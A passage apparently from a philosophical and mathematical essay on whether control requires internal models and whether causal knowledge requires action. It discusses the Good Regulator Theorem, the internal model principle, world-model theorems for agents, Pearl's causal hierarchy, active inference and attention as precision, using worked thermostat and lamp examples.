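An optimal householder need not always respond to the same weather in the same way, though. On overcast days the room stays at 20 whether or not the blinds are drawn, so a householder who tosses a coin between drawing them and doing nothing also keeps the entropy of the room's temperature at 0. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex" and set them aside. The simplest optimal householder always does the same thing in the same weather, for instance lighting the stove in frost, doing nothing under cloud and drawing the blinds in sun. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's actions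 are a function of the system's states, and they count such a regulator as a model of the system for that reason.

The "every" in the title is therefore wrong, because the coin-tossing householder regulates the room perfectly even though their actions are not a function of the weather. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit this observation to blog posts by the mathematical physicist John Baez (2016) and by John Wentworth (2021).

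Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. He objects mainly to the word "model". The proof describes the regulator by the probability of each action given the system's state, so it assumes that the regulator already has perfect information about that state. A device that only passed on the state it received would count as a model. Even if the regulator has to work from indirect evidence, the theorem shows only that it behaves like some regulator that reconstructs the state and then acts on it, and the regulator itself might not reconstruct anything.

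The 2024 explainer *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the function can be constant. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees all year unless someone interferes, the simplest optimal regulator does nothing, regardless of the weather. Its actions are mathematically a function of the weather, but nobody would say that it models the weather. Low entropy is also a poor definition of good regulation. The explainer gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which makes the entropy of the room's temperature very low but is useless. The target has to come from somewhere else, as with the preferences discussed earlier.

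One reader replied that the theorem does not apply to ordinary thermostats, because a thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome, rather than the weather. The explainer's author answered that one can treat the loop as a series of separate steps, but the reader did not accept this for a continuous process.

Conant and Ashby's proof is too weak to support their conclusion that there could "no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment".

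### When a regulator has to keep a model

Wentworth sets out conditions under which a regulator must hold a model in a more ordinary sense. For example, suppose the caretaker of a village hall checks the thermometer in the evening and has to prepare the hall in the morning. The caretaker can keep only a short note overnight, and a message in the morning says who is coming, perhaps a choir or someone delivering orchids. Each visitor needs different preparations, and the caretaker wants to make the best ones every time.

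The note has to contain whatever could matter to any possible visitor, and it should contain nothing else because space is short. If the visitors are varied enough, any two different opinions about the temperature would lead to different preparations for some visitor, so the note cannot merge them. Wentworth proves that the best note is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the full set of probabilities for the state of the system given the evidence. In the cold room, the posterior was a temperature of 17 with a precision of 4.

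The proof needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives at more than one time.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can.
- The later information can set many different tasks, enough that any difference in belief affects at least one of them.

Animals roughly meet these conditions, since brain tissue uses a lot of energy and an animal that notices a stream in the morning does not know whether it will be thirsty or fleeing by the afternoon. But the proof covers only optimal regulators, and no animal is exactly optimal.

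### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a draught removes 6 units of heat an hour from the cold room. A heater that supplies 2 units an hour for every degree below 20 will settle at 17 degrees, where it is 3 degrees short and its 6 units balance the draught. A controller does better if it also keeps a running total of the shortfall and adds heat in proportion to that total. It can settle only at 20 degrees, because the total keeps changing at any other temperature. At 20 degrees, the heat added in proportion to the total exactly replaces the 6 units lost to the draught.

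The total now stays constant, as the draught does, and in that sense the controller contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. If the draught rose and fell once a day, a running total would not be enough, and the controller would need an internal oscillation with the same period.

A heater fixed at 6 units would also offset this draught, but it would fail against a draught of 5. The principle concerns controllers that eliminate the error in the long run for a whole class of disturbances, even if the designer's description of the room is slightly off. The classical version also assumes that the room and the source of the disturbance are linear systems with finitely many variables and laws that do not change over time (Ruffini, 2025, *The Algorithmic Regulator*). Similar results exist for nonlinear systems under further structural assumptions, but there is no equally general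 theorem.

The principle does not apply directly to animals, because brains are not linear and an animal can survive without eliminating errors completely. It is still a better theorem than Conant and Ashby's, because it gives "model" a definite and demanding meaning. The controller models the pattern of the disturbance, which may be a small part of its surroundings. In a discussion under *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explainer, a reader objected that the version presented there seemed to assume its conclusion. The explainer's author largely agreed, but added that Wonham thinks any working controller naturally satisfies the assumptions.

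### A thermostat with beliefs

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks without any apparent model. Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that would cover these agents too, so they ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a regulator as having beliefs. They do not require the regulator to resemble what it regulates.

A thermostat can illustrate their framework. In each one-hour time step, the room warms by a degree if the heater is on and cools by a degree if it is off. The sensor registers only whether the room has fallen to 19 degrees, has risen to 21 or is in between. The heater switches on at 19, switches off at 21 and otherwise stays as it is.

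| Heater | Room now | Room an hour later | Heater then |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | On |

The good set contains every combination of agent and environment that counts as satisfactory, here those with the room between 19 and 21. The system can start in this set and then leave it. If the heater were on with the room at 21, the next temperature would be 22. Virgo and colleagues therefore look for a regulating set, a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. The four rows of the table form one. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

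An observer can read beliefs off this set by listing, for each state of the agent, the temperatures that occur with it. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20. When the heater is off, it "believes" 20 or 21. For this to be a consistent belief map, the beliefs have to change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20, and knows that the heater has been on for an hour, should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then registers 21, the heater goes off, and the belief that goes with "off" includes 21. If the sensor registers neither limit, the room must be at 20, the heater stays on, and the belief that goes with "on" includes 20. In both cases the thermostat's belief is vaguer than the evidence warrants. The definition permits this, because it lets an agent forget things as long as the agent doesn't rule out anything that the evidence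 leaves open.

They prove in theorem 3.4 that an agent is a good regulator for a given good set and regulating set if and only if an observer can interpret it, using beliefs and goals read off those sets, as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is satisfied. The interpretation must also assign a non-contradictory belief to at least one of the agent's states. The proof is short because the belief map contains the same information as the regulating set, arranged differently. The theorem covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, but the agent need not observe its whole environment. It also covers agents that regulate themselves, so an organism that keeps its own temperature steady can be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings.

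The drawback of this generality is that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. Different observers can attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues deny that the choice is arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. An agent can even be interpreted as having a model of an imaginary environment, if it would regulate successfully there.

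Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open. The doorstop has only one state, so they interpret it as having one belief, that the door and everything else are somewhere in the regulating set. The system never leaves that set, so the belief is always true and never needs updating. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that change with the evidence, so we can learn something about what the detective knows from the attributed model. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial and leave open how to measure triviality. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

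The generative models in predictive processing theories are much richer than the doorstop's. This theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that control requires such rich models, since it shows only that successful control requires some model, which may be trivial.

### Shared information

Ruffini defines a model in terms of information. The complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a string of a million zeros is much simpler than the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly is. He treats the world and the regulator as two programs that interact for a fixed time, and compares the world's output with the regulator on and with it off. The regulator is good if the output is simpler with it on, and Δ is the reduction in complexity, measured in bits. A thermostat that turns a jagged temperature record into a nearly flat one has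 a large Δ.

The regulator contains a model of the world, in Ruffini's sense, if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest description of the world's program. He writes M for the number of bits saved. Starting from a prior on which each extra bit of program length halves the probability, he proves that the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the observed output, is at most

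C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If regulation saves 100 bits and the two programs share only 10, the pair's probability is at most C × 2⁻⁹⁰. Ruffini infers that a successful regulator very probably shares a lot of information with its world. The bound applies to each pair separately, however, so the inference also depends on how many pairs with little shared information there are.

The result does not require linearity or perfect regulation, but it assumes that both programs are deterministic. It also uses a measure of complexity that no program can calculate in general, so in practice one has to estimate it by compressing the data. M is symmetrical. If the thermostat's program contains 50 bits of information about the world's, the world's contains 50 bits about the thermostat's, so M does not show which is modelling the other.

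### Agents with distant goals

A theorem from Google DeepMind about artificial agents is the strongest argument that some kinds of control need a substantial model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue many different goals in an environment with finitely many states. The agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Every state can be reached from every other, the environment's laws do not change, and the agent has at least two actions. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, and the number of subgoals is its depth. A world model approximates the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

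They show how to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that a stove catches 70% of the time when someone tries to light it. An experimenter tells the agent to try 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the stove catch at most k times or having it catch more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so it chooses "more than k" if k is 40 and "at most k" if k is 90. The experimenter repeats the question for every k, finds that the agent switches at about 70, and concludes that the stove catches about 70% of the time.

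Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The error in a recovered probability p is then at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a true probability of 0.5, this gives:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
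| 11 | 10% | 0.24 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.07 |

The length of the sequences an agent can complete matters more than how reliably it completes them. An agent that often fails must still contain fairly accurate information about its environment if it completes very long sequences a tenth as often as the best possible agent. It may still know little about rare events, because the bound is on absolute error, and a small absolute error can be many times the probability of a rare event.

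*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose at random. For agents that randomize, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because in the stove example an agent that knew nothing about stoves could choose a door by tossing a coin and still have at least half the best possible chance of success.

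Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its next action must achieve immediately, its choices place no useful limits on the probabilities. An observer can learn which action is likelier to work, but not how likely it is to work. So regulation alone does not require a world model in this sense, and a thermostat that responds only to the present temperature can do without one. An agent needs one to pursue distant goals flexibly.

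Their theorem holds for any sufficiently competent agent, whether it gained its skill by practising, by imitating recordings of other agents, or by having a programmer write it in. The theorem therefore cannot show that an agent has to act to learn a world model.

### From models back to control

These theorems show that successful control implies a model, in one sense or another. They don't show that a system without control lacks a model, which an argument for the necessity of action would need to establish.

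The converse is false in the theorems' senses of "model". A passive learner that has learned from years of weather data may share a great deal of information with the weather, but switching it on does not change the weather, so Ruffini's measure, Δ, is zero.

Virgo and colleagues' mathematics also yields a counterexample. The lemma behind their theorem links consistent beliefs to any set of combinations of system and environment states that the system never leaves, and goals play no part in it. Suppose a clock has no goal, cannot affect anything, and switches between two states every twelve hours, in step with day and night. The resulting pairs of clock state and time of day form such a set, so an observer can interpret the clock as believing that it is day and then, twelve hours later, that it is night.

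Weather forecasters are a more familiar case, since they model storms they cannot steer. A defender of the necessity of control could fairly reply that forecasters regulate their own bodies and much else. But this changes the claim from "one must control a thing to model it" to "a modeller must control something". The theorems do not support the second claim, and forecasters are not counterexamples to it, because they all control something. Testing it would require a system that models its input and controls nothing, as a passive learner would.

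The defender might instead say that predicting is already a kind of control, because a forecaster's outputs keep the size of its errors within a desired range. One could fit this into Conant and Ashby's framework by taking tomorrow's weather as the system's state, the forecast as the action and the error as the outcome. But then a passive learner counts as a regulator, because it adjusts its predictions to keep its errors small. Control is then necessary by definition, and its necessity no longer gives a reason to think that a mind has to act on the world. This is close to what Hohwy means when he calls perception and action equally inferential.

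### Did models evolve for control?

Seth's account does not need the converse. It may be enough for him that nervous systems evolved models because models helped animals keep their bodies in working order. There is a good argument for this: natural selection can favour a model only if it affects what an animal does or how its body runs. A lineage that modelled its surroundings perfectly but did nothing with the knowledge would spend energy on the brain tissue and get no advantage from it.

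Conant and Ashby describe one benefit that models could bring, which is responding to a disturbance before it causes an error. A centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools, but this corrects an error only after it has occurred. If someone blows ice-cold air over a cow, however, the temperature inside its brain rises without falling first, because the skin senses the cold and the body produces heat before the blood cools. They argue that correcting errors can never remove them entirely, whereas responding to their causes can in principle, and that higher animals have evolved towards the better method. The cow does not need an elaborate model for this, since a fixed connection from skin to liver might do. Longer delays and more varied needs favour a richer one, as the results of Wentworth and of Richens and colleagues suggest.

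The theorems make the evolutionary story more plausible but don't prove it. Selection does not produce optimal regulators, and an animal may get by with a collection of reflexes where a theorist would expect a model. The agents from artificial life show how much behaviour a simple mechanism can produce in the right environment.

If the story is true of every animal, it explains why models exist in nature and supports the causal claim about action as far as evolution is concerned. But it does not follow that a model must involve control. Similarly, human hands evolved for gripping and can also play the piano. Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on its function, and that its function depends on what selection preserved it for. On their view, a state's history would matter more. But a passive learner's states also have such a history, because training preserves whatever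 reduces prediction error. They would have the function of predicting, and it is hard to see why that should disqualify them from representing anything.

Models built for control might still differ in content from models built for prediction. A regulator with a few fixed tasks can ignore anything irrelevant to them, whereas a predictor has to account for everything in its input. The difference shrinks as the tasks become more varied. Wentworth's result shows that a regulator that might face any task has to store the Bayesian posterior, which is also what an ideal predictor calculates from the same evidence. Given the same reading, the cold-room system without a heater would arrive at the same estimate as a caretaker who had to be ready for any visitor.

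The caretaker also has to know what lighting the stove would do. The model recovered in Richens and colleagues' theorem gives a probability for each result of each action. Last winter's temperature log doesn't contain this information unless it also records when someone lit the stove.

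## What can be learned only by intervening

Hohwy argues that a system without active inference would have only shallow, associative knowledge of causes. It would learn which events occur together but not which ones cause the others. That would be awkward for a theory that treats perception as inferring the hidden causes of sensory input.

The cold room shows how the limitation could arise. In the model so far, the temperature causes the reading. The room varies around 20 degrees with a precision of 1, and the thermometer adds noise with a precision of 3. In a reversed model, the reading causes the temperature. Readings vary around 20 with a precision of 3/4, and the room settles around a point three quarters of the way from 20 to the reading, with a precision of 4. The reversed model is absurd, but it gives every combination of reading and temperature exactly the same probability as the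 first, so after a reading of 16 both give an estimate of 17. The models differ only about what happens if someone interferes, for example by holding a match under the thermometer until it shows 24. The room then stays at around 20 degrees in the first model but warms to about 23 in the reversed one.

A system can be excellent at perceptual inference while its model mistakes effects for causes. If it can also act, it can test the direction of causation by changing one thing and observing whether the other changes.

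### Two lamps

In a simpler case, we can calculate how much we learn from one intervention. Every evening someone looks out at two lamps, X and Y, in a house across the street. Each lamp is on half the time, and on 90% of evenings they are either both on or both off. X may control Y through a switch that fails one time in ten, or Y may control X in the same way.

Whether X causes Y or Y causes X, both lamps are on 45% of the time, both are off 45%, and each is on alone 5%. Whatever the watcher sees on a given evening is therefore equally probable under either hypothesis, and a thousand evenings would not change the odds between them.

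Now the watcher crosses the street and switches X on by hand, which overrides whatever normally controls it. If X causes Y, then Y will be on with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, switching X on doesn't affect Y, which will be on with probability 0.5. Finding Y on therefore favours "X causes Y" by 1.8 to 1, and finding it off favours "Y causes X" by 5 to 1.

With even prior odds, the watcher expects Y to be on with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The expected information from one trial is the entropy of that forecast minus the average entropy that would remain if the watcher knew which hypothesis was true:

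H(0.7) − ½[H(0.9) + H(0.5)] = 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits

where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability p. Settling the question completely would take 1 bit, so one trial does not teach much. But trials accumulate. If X does cause Y, about eight of them bring the odds to 20 to 1. That is a typical figure, and individual runs vary a lot: if Y comes on in all eight trials, the odds are 110 to 1, and if it comes on in seven, they are only 12 to 1.

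A third possibility is that a hidden timer controls both lamps, and each lamp follows it about 95% of the time. The watcher would see the same four figures. The table gives the probability that the second lamp is on.

| What the watcher does | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees X on, then looks at Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switches X on, then looks at Y | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
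| Switches Y on, then looks at X | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Seth's three uses of action call for different rows of this table. Suppose the watcher believes that X causes Y. Acting to confirm the belief could mean glancing at Y whenever X is on. Y will be on nine times out of ten, as the watcher expects, but this is true under all three hypotheses. Acting to disconfirm the belief means looking for an outcome that is unlikely if the belief is true but not if the other hypotheses are, so the watcher should switch X on and see whether Y stays off. If Y often stays off, two hypotheses remain, and switching X on again cannot decide between them because both give Y a 0.5 chance of being on. To decide between them, the watcher has to switch Y on.

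Seth points out that choosing actions in any of these ways requires counterfactual predictions. A system that stores only how often X and Y occur together has the information in only the first of the table's three rows.

### Why more observation does not help

The lamps are an example of a general result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021), which builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three layers. Questions in the first layer are about seeing, such as how likely Y is to be on, given that X is on. Those in the second are about doing, such as how likely Y would be to come on if someone switched X on. Those in the third are about imagining, such as whether Y, which came on after someone switched X on, would have come on anyway.

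They describe the world by a structural causal model, which contains a set of observed variables, a mechanism that determines each of them from other variables, and probabilities for unobserved background factors. With the complete model, one could answer any question in the three layers. Learners do not have it, and usually have data from only one layer.

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, data from a lower layer almost never determine the answers in a higher one. "Almost never" means that if someone drew structural causal models at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be 0. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for every model there is another that predicts the same observations but a different effect for some intervention. The proof assumes finitely many observed variables and no causal loops.

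Part of the proof generalizes the hidden timer. If any of the variables depend on one another, you can always construct a rival model in which a single hidden factor fixes all of them and none affects any other. If the variables are unrelated, a different construction is necessary. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of a medical treatment with four equally common kinds of patient.

| Kind of patient | Receives treatment | Recovers | Would recover if treated |
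|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | No | Yes |

In a hypothetical group of patients, half of those treated recover, and so do half of those untreated. An observer sees no connection between treatment and recovery, just as if the treatment did nothing. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters, because the treatment would help only the patients who aren't receiving it.

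Bareinboim and colleagues note that no amount of data or computation makes up for a missing layer, so a more powerful learner would have the same problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves a version of the theorem for models built from neural networks. For almost any true model, some neural model matches it perfectly on observational data but differs from it under intervention.

The theorem also limits learners that act. A randomized trial, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, gives second-layer data. Suppose the treatment has no effect and half of all patients recover regardless. Or suppose it cures half the patients and prevents recovery in the other half, who would have recovered without it. In both cases, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so the trial can't distinguish the two cases. No other experiment can either, because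 nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. An agent that experimented forever would still be ignorant of many causal facts. If shallow knowledge means being unable to answer questions one layer above one's data, agents have shallow knowledge too. Defenders of action need to explain why a mind must reach the second layer but need not go further.

A possible reason is that causal claims just are claims about interventions. The philosopher James Woodward holds this view, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) adopts it as background. On that view, someone who knows only the first layer knows nothing about causes. But an intervention need not be the work of an agent, since the moon causes the tides even though nobody has ever moved it.

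### How a system could choose its experiments

Hohwy's argument concerns what action makes it possible to learn. Active inference also includes an account of why a system would bother to learn it. Expected free energy, which appeared earlier as the sum of risk and ambiguity, can equally take the form

G = (expected cost of outcomes) − (expected information)

Expected free energy has two terms. The first is the expected negative logarithm of an outcome's preferred probability, so it is higher for actions likely to lead to outcomes with a low preferred probability. The second, the epistemic term, measures how much the system expects an action to change its beliefs about hidden causes. This term is subtracted, so informative actions have a lower expected free energy.

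For example, suppose the watcher doesn't know whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and the only options are to look at Y, or to switch X on and then look at Y. All figures are in bits.

| | Look at Y | Switch X on, look at Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information | 0 | 0.15 |
| G if the watcher has no preference | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| G if the watcher wants Y off | 1.74 | 2.22 |

In the second row, each outcome carries a 1-bit penalty, so the options differ only in how informative they are, and the watcher chooses to experiment. In the last row, the watcher prefers Y to be off with probability 0.9. Switching X on makes Y more likely to be on, and the 0.15 bits of information gained don't make up for that. So under the formula, a system is curious but also has a reason to suppress its curiosity when experiments are likely to produce outcomes it doesn't want.

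The 0.15 in the table depends on the distinction between observation and intervention. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on another critique of the free-energy principle, argues that active inference conflates the two. When a light comes on in a house, it is reasonable to conclude that somebody is at home. Someone who turned on the light and then drew the same conclusion would be making a basic mistake. To avoid it, a learner has to treat its own action as coming from outside the system it is modelling. The commentary cites evidence that even rats treat a light or a noise as a signal for food when it occurs by itself, but respond differently when they have produced it by pressing something.

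Suppose a system does not distinguish switching lamp X on from seeing it on. After it switches X on, both hypotheses give a probability of 0.9 that Y is on, so the system expects no information from the experiment and has no reason to cross the street to check. If it crosses anyway and finds Y off, it still learns nothing about which hypothesis is true, because both made that outcome equally unlikely. The epistemic term can therefore reward an experiment only if the system's model already represents it as an intervention.

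The objection is not fatal, because a generative model can contain a separate set of probabilities for each action, and a system that compares courses of action needs something of the sort. But those probabilities must come from somewhere. In the simulation by Buckley and colleagues, the programmers supplied them. The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that a system acquires causal understanding just by minimizing free energy. That idea is common enough that a doctoral thesis at the University of Sussex, *Active inference, causal cognition, and structure in the world*, criticizes it. The thesis cites Clark, Friston and Hohwy as sources of the claim that a system with a generative model can infer the causes of its input or learn causal structure.

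### Eye movements as experiments

Human eyes jump from one point to another around 100,000 times a day, in movements called saccades. In *Perceptions as Hypotheses*, Friston, Adams and colleagues (2012) propose that each saccade is an optimal experiment, which gathers data to test beliefs about what is causing the visual input.

*Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* describes a simulation in which an agent looks at a picture of an upright face and sees only a small part of it at a time. The agent considers three hypotheses, that the face is upright, upside down or rotated. Before each of its eight saccades, it computes the expected free energy of looking at each place. Looking where one hypothesis predicts an eye, another a mouth and the third a cheek could immediately show which is right, while looking where all three predict bare skin would not help the agent choose between them.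 Places it has just looked at become less worth looking at because they can no longer reduce uncertainty, and the places most worth looking at change as the agent grows more confident.

Seth doubts that the 2012 model covers all three of his uses of action. The model assumes that only one perceptual hypothesis is in force at a time, which he thinks rules out looking in order to decide between hypotheses. The eyes would instead look for what the current hypothesis predicts. Looking this way can still expose a false hypothesis. In *Embodied inference and spatial cognition*, a hypothesis that predicts a nose does not survive for long if the eyes look for the nose and find none.

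The evidence from people is mixed. *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* uses a model of this kind to explain how healthy people search a scene. It cites Itti and Baldi's finding that the places that most change a viewer's beliefs attract attention more strongly than places that are merely unpredictable. (Television static is unpredictable, but looking at it teaches the viewer nothing.) But in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, Morvan and Maloney (2012) gave people a simple search task with three tokens, in which the best strategy changed abruptly once the tokens were far enough apart or reached a certain size. None of the participants changed strategy, and they performed far below the ideal. Human saccades are probably not optimal, but they could still be experiments, though less efficient ones.

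A saccade changes which part of a scene reaches the eye, but it does not change the causal relations in the scene. Looking at lamp Y, for example, does not change lamp Y, so saccades belong in the first row of the lamp table. A passive viewer who happened to see the same parts of the face in the same order could draw the same conclusions about it. Choosing where to look saves time, which is a great advantage to an animal, but the causal hierarchy theorem still applies.

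The one exception is that a saccade intervenes on the relation between the eyes and the image. *Actions as perceptual experiments* (Zimmermann and Pomè, 2026) reviews evidence that the brain uses the small errors left after saccades to recalibrate where things appear to be. Some of what the brain learns this way is about itself, and a system without movable eyes would have no such facts to learn.

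### What a passive observer can work out

The theorem rules out inferring causes from observation alone, but real observers usually have assumptions as well. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those that suffice for conclusions about associations. A passive observer who can make the right assumptions can learn about causes in several ways.

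The lamp example leaves out which lamp comes on first. Suppose a camera shows that X always comes on a fifth of a second before Y. Since effects don't precede their causes, Y does not cause X. This rules out one of the three hypotheses, but a hidden timer could still be switching on both lamps, with a delay for Y. A barometer likewise falls before a storm without causing it. Still, any system that predicts a stream of input also receives the time order of that input, so the original example understates what a passive learner can do.

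Suppose that in winter X is on 80% of the time and the wiring is unchanged. If X causes Y, Y will still be on 90% of the time when X is on and 10% of the time when it is off. If Y causes X, Y must be on 87.5% of the time for X to be on 80% of the time. Y will then be on 98% of the time when X is on and 44% of the time when it is off. The watcher can therefore use the winter evenings to tell the two hypotheses apart, which a thousand autumn evenings did not allow. To do so, the watcher has to assume that winter changed how often the controlling lamp comes on but not the wiring.

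An observer can sometimes tell cause from effect without intervening, by using the form of the relation between them. Someone burns between one and six logs a day, each number equally often, and the room warms by one degree per log, plus one extra degree with probability one half. If the room warmed by one degree, there was one log. If it warmed by four, there were three or four. Suppose the observer assumes that an effect always equals some function of its cause plus a scatter that does not depend on the cause. The data fit this assumption if the logs cause the warming, but not if the warming causes the logs, because the number of logs varies when the rise is four degrees but not when it is one. The method depends on the shapes of the distributions, though. With bell-shaped scatter and straight-line relations, both directions fit equally well, which is why the reversed model of the cold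 room worked.

**Patterns among several variables.** Suppose the sun shines independently of whether someone lights the stove, and the room is warm if either happens. An observer who records all three will find that sun and stove are unrelated overall, but that every warm day without the stove was sunny. If warmth caused both the sun to shine and the stove to burn, the two would normally occur together. The observer can therefore conclude that warmth causes neither, assuming their independence isn't the result of several influences happening to cancel out. Researchers call this assumption faithfulness. Bareinboim and colleagues consider it arguably mild and report that it often reveals fragments of the causal structure. It fails for the patients in the earlier table, where the treatment has an effect that leaves no trace in the data.

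If the watcher has a wiring plan showing that X controls Y, and knows that there is no hidden timer, observation is enough to work out that switching X on would make Y come on with probability 0.9. Bareinboim and colleagues show that, in general, anyone with a correct diagram of what affects what can calculate the effect of any intervention from observations, provided there are no hidden common causes. *The Causal-Neural Connection* finds that building the diagram into a neural model can, under some conditions, make the model's predictions about interventions correct. An animal might have inherited part of its diagram through evolution.

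A defender of action could object that the observer's conclusions depend entirely on these assumptions, and that checking them would require experiments. This is partly right, but experiments need assumptions too. When the watcher crosses the street and switches X on, the conclusion holds only if doing so did not disturb Y in some other way, for example by tripping over its cable. An experimenter usually needs fewer and more plausible assumptions than an observer, which is a good reason to experiment, but the difference is one of degree.

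### Does it matter who intervened?

The most important way to learn passively is from other people's actions. Suppose the resident switches X on by hand on eight evenings, records whether Y comes on each time, and gives the notes to the watcher. Each time Y came on still favours "X causes Y" by 1.8 to 1, and each time it stayed off still favours "Y causes X" by 5 to 1. The watcher reaches the same odds as someone who had pressed the switch, because Bayes' rule contains no term for who pressed it.

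The watcher does have to know that the resident set X by hand, and that the decision did not depend on anything else that affects Y. If the resident switches X on only when guests are coming, and the guests always switch Y on, the notes will make it look as if X affects Y. The table of patients has the same problem. Someone chose to treat each patient who received the treatment, so the data are a record of interventions, but they do not show the treatment's effect because the choice depended on the patient's condition. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves a related limit on how far anyone can use electronic health records to separate a patient's physiology from the process of care. If the records do not determine how outcomes depend on the patient's underlying state, they do not determine what changing that state would do either.

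The learner's own actions have the same weakness. Someone who lights the stove whenever the morning feels cold will find, over a winter, that mornings with the stove lit are colder than mornings without. To learn what the stove does, the person has to light it on some mornings for reasons unrelated to the cold, perhaps by tossing a coin, or allow for how cold it was beforehand. Intervening oneself is therefore not sufficient for learning what X does to Y, and the resident's notes show that it is not necessary either. What matters is that something set X independently of the other influences on Y, and that the learner knows this.

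Whatever does the intervening need not be a person. Discussing how a perceiver experiences a tomato as a solid object, Wiese suggested that encoding how the tomato would look if the wind blew, or if it fell, may be just as relevant as encoding how it would look if the perceiver moved. Seth replied that such expectations are secondary and by definition do not involve active inference, since the perceiver has to wait for the wind. Seth may be right about what makes a tomato look real, but a perceiver can still gain causal knowledge from the wind's effects, provided that the wind blows for reasons unrelated to the tomato. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* makes the related point that whether an event counts as an intervention depends on the agent, since one agent's intervention is an ordinary worldly cause from another's perspective.

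A learner that acts still has some advantages. It usually knows when it has acted, whereas someone reading a record may have to guess which events were interventions. It can also choose the intervention that would answer its current question, while a passive learner depends on someone else having made it. Experiments discussed below test whether people learn more from data they chose themselves than from the same data chosen by someone else. The theorem by Richens and colleagues places no condition on how an agent learned what actions do.

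Hohwy's argument therefore supports a conclusion about some passive learners, not all of them. Learning about causes requires either assumptions or a world in which something varies independently, and a learner that acts can produce that variation itself. A passive learner that received a single undisturbed stream of input and had no useful built-in assumptions would have only the associative knowledge he describes. A passive learner whose input included experiments, and that could recognize them as experiments, need not be limited to that knowledge.

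Animals rely on causal knowledge that they could not safely get by experiment. Seth notes that organisms should not keep pushing their essential variables to the edge of what they can survive just to check that the variables return. A newborn animal breathes harder when its blood oxygen falls, though it has never tested what happens if it doesn't. Its ancestors varied, and those whose bodies responded wrongly died. The knowledge came from something like a long series of trials that the animal itself did not carry out.

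## Whether shifting attention is already a kind of action

People sample a scene by moving their eyes, but they can also shift attention while their eyes stay still. Someone who looks steadily at the centre of a screen can attend to its lower left corner, and will then respond sooner to anything that appears there. The shift changes neither the screen nor the light that reaches the eye. Some predictive-processing theorists still count it as something the person does, and if they are right, people who cannot move may still be acting.

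### Attention as precision

Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, propose that attention is the process of inferring how precise one's signals are. The brain then gives more weight to prediction errors from sources it takes to be reliable. In the cold room, the system expects 20 degrees with a precision of 1, and the thermometer reads 16. The system's resulting belief about the temperature depends on how precise it takes the thermometer to be.

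| Precision of the thermometer | Typical error of a reading | Belief after a reading of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.7 degrees | 19 |
| 3 | 0.6 degrees | 17 |
| 9 | 0.3 degrees | 16.4 |

The room and the reading are the same in every row, so a system that sets its own precision can change what it believes without moving or receiving new data.

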